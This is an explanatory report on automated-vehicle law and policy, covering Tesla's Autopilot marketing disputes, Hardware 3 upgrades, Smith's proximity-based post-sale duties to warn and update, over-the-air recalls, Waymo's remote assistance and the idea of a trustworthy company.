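The judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The decision, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), placed Tesla's naming in "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for a month.

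Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and on 17 February 2026 the DMV confirmed that it would not suspend either licence. Four days earlier, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding that it was a false advertiser, according to Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026).

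Adding "supervised" satisfied the DMV, but "self-driving (supervised)" is a contradiction under Smith's definition. The blog post *California Law Tries To Force Tesla To Rename 'FSD' Product*, about a separate state law on such names, had anticipated that Tesla might comply by changing the wording slightly. It also doubted that Tesla's customers were as confused as the public and legislators. Regulators obtained a larger change in Europe, where Tesla began calling the system "Assisted Driving" in several countries in October 2026. Germany had secured the change by promising to support quick approval across the European Union, according to 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom* (2026).

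Buyers have found it harder to get their money back. A federal judge in California had allowed thousands of them to sue together over Tesla's claim that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that an appeals court threw out that order on 16 October 2026 because the buyers could not show that everyone in the group had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false. Law360 reports that the buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider the ruling.

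### Cars that outlast their computers

The hardware claim is also where Smith's worry about ageing has proved most accurate. About four million Teslas have a driving computer called Hardware 3, introduced in 2019, which Tesla has admitted cannot support unsupervised driving. It has an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth, so in July 2026 Tesla sent these cars a slimmed-down version of its latest software. Within two weeks many owners were complaining of overheating, and some needed new computers, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD升级引HW3电脑过热故障，400万车主存隐患* (2026). Blocked radiators and low coolant had caused such faults before, and Tesla has not confirmed that the update was responsible.

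Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the computers in the cars of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving. In July 2026 the company still offered no timetable, and Musk pointed to future computers still in development, according to Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026). In October Tesla skipped one of the top shareholder questions, which was about the upgrades, on its earnings call but promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars the next year, as Lambert reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

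Smith mainly feared that outdated automation would stay in use and hurt people. Most of these owners instead complain that the feature they paid for has not arrived, though their cars still run and receive updates. Private repose would not help them. But his question about who pays does apply, and so far the owners have borne the cost of the delay.

Some cars have also remained in use after their manufacturers failed. Fisker, a Californian electric car company, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, about a year after it began delivering its Ocean SUV in the United States. The Ocean was an ordinary car with a human driver, but it depended on Fisker for software, and thousands of owners were left without a manufacturer to supply updates or parts. They formed an association to find both themselves.

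## Connectivity: communication, updates and makers' liability, 2012 to 2026

Many people assumed that self-driving cars navigated by exchanging messages with each other or following instructions from a central computer. Reporters often wrote of driverless cars talking to one another, and a political advertisement in Florida attacked a state senator's interest in legalising "driverless remote-controlled cars". Smith thought this belief encouraged an all-or-nothing view of automation, in which no car on a highway could drive itself until every car there could. Because Americans keep their cars for so long, anyone who held that view would expect to wait decades for self-driving cars.

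Several famous research vehicles drove without messages from other vehicles (V2V) or roadside equipment (V2I): Stanley, Stanford's winner of the 2005 desert race; Boss, Carnegie Mellon's winner of the 2007 urban contest; Shelley, an Audi that Stanford engineers automated; and Google's fleet. They typically lacked the radio for such messages, known as dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). They also relied less on satellite navigation than people believed, and generally did not even sound a horn.

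In Ann Arbor, Michigan, by contrast, the US Department of Transportation was testing DSRC in nearly 3,000 ordinary cars with human drivers. Experts therefore called the Ann Arbor cars "connected" and the research vehicles "automated". A few systems were both, such as the truck and car platoons demonstrated on three continents.

Smith accepted the distinction but thought it had led people to treat connectivity as another name for DSRC. Cars had been connected by other means for years. In 1996 General Motors launched OnStar, which links cars to a call centre over the mobile phone network. In 2012 Tesla began updating its cars' software over the air. The first updates made small changes to things like the dashboard display and radio, but a later one changed how the car moved, making it creep forward at low speed like a petrol car. Ford was still posting USB sticks to some 300,000 customers in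 2012 to update their entertainment systems.

Smith expected automated vehicles to need new maps and algorithms throughout their lives, and manufacturers to build these from data the vehicles sent back. An automated vehicle would therefore be connected even if it never used DSRC.

### The retreat from V2V

A V2V radio is little use to its owner until many other cars have one, so the plan for DSRC depended on the government requiring the radios. In December 2016 NHTSA proposed requiring them in new cars. The industry was divided over whether DSRC or a newer cellular technology should carry the messages, and the agency never finished the rule. In November 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, which allocates radio spectrum, opened more than half of the DSRC band to Wi-Fi and similar uses and assigned the rest to the cellular technology. NHTSA formally withdrew its proposal in 2023.

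Waymo opened its driverless service to the public a month before the commission's decision. The experts were right that automated driving did not have to wait for V2V.

### The confusing bridge

Smith uses the term "proximity" for a company's information about, access to and control over its products, their users and their uses. A carmaker in 1980 had little proximity because it rarely knew who was driving its cars or how well they were working. A carmaker that receives data from its cars and can change their software has a great deal.

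To show why this matters legally, the chapter imagines a newly built bridge that confuses a crash avoidance system. The manufacturer sold the affected cars years earlier, but reports of the problem reach it, and it has both the technical means and the contractual right to update them. It could:

- do nothing
- warn drivers and leave the system alone
- send out a fix immediately
- test the fix thoroughly before sending it
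- switch the system off until a tested fix is ready

For either kind of fix, it must also decide whether owners may refuse. Every choice could prevent some crashes and contribute to others. A hurried fix may introduce a fault on roads where the system used to work, but cars remain at risk at the bridge during testing. Switching the system off protects drivers at the bridge but removes a safety feature everywhere else. A speaker in Hogan Lovells' *Over-the-air software updates for IoT devices* points out that deactivating something for safety can also create a warranty problem, because it takes away what the customer bought.

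Smith concludes that the manufacturer may have to defend its choice in court, perhaps even if nobody crashes. It would have had far fewer such choices to defend without proximity.

### A duty to warn

*Proximity-Driven Liability*, published in final form in the *Georgetown Law Journal* in 2014, analyses the law behind the bridge example. It starts from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of American law that courts often follow but need not. The Restatement recognises a post-sale duty to warn, under which a seller may be liable for failing to warn people of a danger after selling the product. The duty applies only if a reasonable seller would have given the warning, which requires four conditions to be met. Smith argues that proximity makes each condition easier to satisfy.

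| Condition | Why it used to limit the duty | What proximity changes |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk | Monitoring products in use was usually too burdensome | Cars report errors and unusual braking to the manufacturer |
| The seller can identify the people to warn and can assume they don't know of the risk | Sales records named the original buyers | Leases, subscriptions and user agreements identify later users too |
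| A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it | Sellers often had no direct way to contact users | The product can display the warning itself |
| The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning | The Restatement's commentary calls such warnings "invariably costly" | An electronic message to most users is cheap |

The argument is strongest for people who use the product, because a pedestrian whom the car might hit won't see a message on its dashboard. Smith accepts that reaching everyone at risk could remain expensive. He also leaves open whether courts would count the loss of privacy as part of the burden of warning people. If they did, the monitoring that makes warnings easier would also be a reason not to require them.

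More information also affects the ordinary claim that a product was defective when sold. If a manufacturer learns of a danger from its first year of sales and sells the same model unchanged for a second year, someone injured by a second-year car can argue that the company knew of the danger before selling the car. A post-sale duty would give someone injured by an identical first-year car, who can't make that argument, another way to recover.

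### A duty to update

Because a warning does not repair a product, Smith also considers a duty to update, which includes recalling and retrofitting products. He admits that courts had repeatedly refused to impose this duty. An Illinois court, for example, said in 1999 that such a duty would make manufacturers guarantee that old products always met current safety standards. Smith sees two ways around this resistance.

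One option is for courts to treat an update or a subscription payment as a new sale, and to judge the software by what the seller could have known and done at the latest transaction. If a car built in 2021 received its driving software in 2024, the court would treat that software as a 2024 product. The injured person could bring a familiar claim for defective design, and the court would not have to recognise a new duty.

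The other relies on the manufacturer's continuing control. The three leading cases that recognised a duty to update were all about aircraft, whose manufacturers normally kept advising customers about maintenance and operation. Douglas Richmond, a legal scholar who opposed the duty, found that it applied only if the danger was too serious for a warning to deal with, the manufacturer could find the owners, and the manufacturer could regain control of the product. Connected cars make the last two conditions much easier to establish.

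Smith discusses several objections to such a duty. Legislatures and agencies may be better placed than courts to create it, and proximity doesn't change that. The duty might also discourage companies from making products they can update, since a company that couldn't update a car could say it had no duty to do so. Smith replies that courts might eventually treat the lack of remote updates as a design defect in itself. That would close the loophole, but courts would have to make a second large change in the law for the first to work. Finally, the duty might lead companies to make products that wear out sooner. Smith thinks this could sometimes improve safety, because newer machines are often safer, though he sets aside the wider costs of replacing them quickly.

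Control over users could create a further obligation. Courts have held people liable for supplying a car to someone they knew to be unfit to drive. A company that knows a customer is misusing its product, and could prevent it, begins to resemble those defendants. Smith suggests that a company may not be protected by deliberately avoiding such knowledge.

Smith argues that these risks will lead many companies to stay closer to the products they have sold, rather than keep their distance. Uncertain liability is hard to price or insure, and a company with more control can reduce the uncertainty. It can retire old products, a strategy Smith calls private repose. It can also restrict automated driving to certain routes or weather and relax the limits as it learns, or charge different prices for city and country trips. This greater proximity may in turn create more liability. Smith calls this a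 spiral, but he warns that other forces could change its direction.

### Courts and legislators

American courts have mostly not followed Smith on updates. Bexis, a blogger who argues the manufacturers' side, lists rulings from dozens of states that reject a general duty to recall or retrofit. New York's highest court rejected such a duty in 2010 in a case about a lift truck, as did a federal court in Alaska in December 2025 in a case against Subaru. The Restatement allows liability only if a company carelessly carries out a recall that the government ordered or the company began voluntarily. Judges usually reason that agencies are better equipped to weigh the costs, a point Smith had conceded.

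Many of these cases concern products such as forklifts, tyres and power saws, which nobody could repair remotely, so they are weaker evidence about a car that its manufacturer can change overnight. The Michigan Supreme Court's 1995 refusal, which Bexis counts among the rejections, applied "absent some assumption of a duty or some controlling relationship". That wording leaves room for Smith's argument, though a plaintiff would still have to persuade a court to use it.

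Smith suggests that the exception for voluntary recalls could also apply to a software update that works as a recall, so that the company must carry out the update with reasonable care. Until courts recognise a duty to begin the update, however, a company that attempts a repair may face a claim it could have avoided by doing nothing.

The European Union went further in its Product Liability Directive of 2024, which counts software as a product. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect results from the lack of an update that was needed for safety and was within the manufacturer's control. It does not itself require manufacturers to supply updates, and a manufacturer can escape liability if the owner fails to install one. Still, a manufacturer's control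 over updates now extends its liability beyond the date of sale, much as Smith proposed. The new rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so their effect in court is not yet known.

Data sent back to a manufacturer can also help an injured person even if the law places no new duty on the manufacturer. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's driver assistance ran a stop sign and hit two people, killing one of them. Tesla said for years that it did not have key data about the crash. After an independent expert recovered the data from the car, Tesla acknowledged that it had a copy on its servers. The jury's verdict included $200 million in punitive damages, and the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

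Smith told senators that the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose contracts require private arbitration of disputes. His earlier paper had treated continuing contracts with users mainly as a source of control, which could create duties, but these contracts can also keep users' claims out of court.

### Recalls by software

Federal law requires manufacturers to notify NHTSA of safety defects and remedy them, whatever state courts decide about a common-law duty. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles, its largest recall until then, after regulators found that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Autoblog's *How Over-the-Air Updates Like Tesla's Are Changing the Recall Game* explains that Tesla planned to send the remedy over the air. Some people objected that a software update was not really a recall.

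Smith (2024), in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, disagreed, arguing that an update is a recall if it fixes an unreasonable safety risk but not if it improves a system that is already reasonably safe. He distinguishes "physical" from "virtual" recalls and notes that an easy repair does not make the original danger less serious. Virtual recalls spare owners a trip to the garage and may reach nearly every car, which physical recalls seldom do. They also give manufacturers less time for decisions like the one about the bridge. A manufacturer that once had weeks may now have seconds to decide whether to disable a feature, limit it or leave it running.

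Whether an update counts as a recall or an improvement is open to dispute, and companies have some reason to misclassify it. In 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall when it sent out software to help Autopilot detect emergency vehicles' lights. Raviv (2025), in *Over-the-Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers*, warns that misclassifying an update risks investigations and penalties, and advises companies to adopt a detailed process for classifying updates.

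Waymo's recalls show that a remote update can reach a whole fleet but may not fix the problem. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes, because the software misjudged how the truck would move while under tow. Waymo updated its whole fleet and filed a recall. Two years later it recalled its software because cars had passed stopped school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update. Until a fix works, a company must decide how much its cars may do, like the manufacturer in the bridge example.

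Automation may also widen what counts as a defect. Under federal law, a car is not necessarily defective because its owner has neglected it or its passengers are not wearing seat belts. Smith told the Senate in February 2026 that an automated driving system could be defective if it starts a trip under either of those conditions.

### Help from a distance

Driverless cars also depend on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a vehicle while the vehicle's own system continues to drive. The chapter mentions this kind of connection only briefly, in its remarks on supervised shuttles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its staff cannot steer or brake a truck, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered will still carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

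Waymo's letter to Markey said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. About half of its assistants worked in the Philippines. A car sends them a question, such as how to get round an obstacle, and can reject the answer. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone replies.

The ratio works only if few cars need an answer at the same time, and many did during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymo explained that its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests for confirmation formed a backlog.

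Smith wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo gave that explanation, and he considers several possible causes. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless links, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account fits the last cause best, although a surge of requests could overwhelm even a well-managed queue. Smith also says that a car arguably belongs at level 3 of automation instead of level 4 if it waits for help by stopping in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not stop.

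He noticed that some of the stranded cars were blocking others. Clearing them might have required freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. The popular belief in a central computer is therefore slightly more accurate than the experts allowed. Although a single car can drive without coordination, a company with thousands of cars in one city may need to coordinate them to get them out of each other's way.

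### From products to services

The chapter ends by arguing that shuttles, pilot projects and remote updates all point towards services, in which a company operates the shuttle, manages the pilot or maintains the software, and customers pay for as long as they use it. In an email quoted in Stanford CIS's *Lyft sees robot taxis approaching fast*, Smith later predicted that fleets would appeal to most developers and consumers, especially people on lower incomes, and that this could speed up adoption.

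Waymo followed this model by selling rides and keeping its cars. Some companies that sell cars have adopted it in part by renting out automated features. Tesla began offering Full Self-Driving by monthly subscription in 2021 and stopped selling it outright in the United States in February 2026. Mercedes-Benz offered its level 3 system to American customers for an annual fee. These arrangements resemble a model Smith described in 2013, in which the customer buys the hardware and pays over time to use the automation.

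A subscription makes the customer dependent on the company's decisions. When OnStar's mobile phone carriers switched from analogue to digital networks, owners whose cars had only analogue equipment lost the service and sued.

Smith cautions companies against offering services instead of products merely to escape product liability. Strict product liability applies only to products, but somebody in the supply chain will probably have sold one. Classifying something as a product can also help either side, since it may give an injured person warranty remedies and a company the protection of statutes that limit product liability claims.

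### The trustworthy company

Smith's later work gives companies an even larger role. In his slides *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, Smith (2019) suggests asking whether the company behind a technology deserves trust, rather than whether the public trusts the technology. He developed the idea in an article for the *Georgetown Law Journal* that was still forthcoming in February 2026. His outline of *The Trustworthy Company* requires a company to explain why it believes its product is reasonably safe, to be candid about failures, and to supervise the product throughout its life.

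Directly proving that an automated driving system is safe takes millions of miles of real driving, so regulators need some way to judge it earlier. Smith thinks the company's trustworthiness is the best available proxy for safety. Supervising a product throughout its life resembles the duty to update that courts had refused to impose, but Smith treats it as a standard by which regulators and the public can judge a company before anyone is hurt.

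Smith's main example of failure is Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators video of the first collision without mentioning the dragging, and later paid a criminal fine. Smith assumed every other company would redesign its vehicles to detect what was underneath them, but after Waymo cars killed a cat and then a dog, he told senators he had apparently been wrong.

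A company's trustworthiness is an imperfect substitute for evidence of how safely its vehicles drive, because a candid company can still build an unsafe system. Regulators would also have to judge a company's candour largely from data the company collects and controls.
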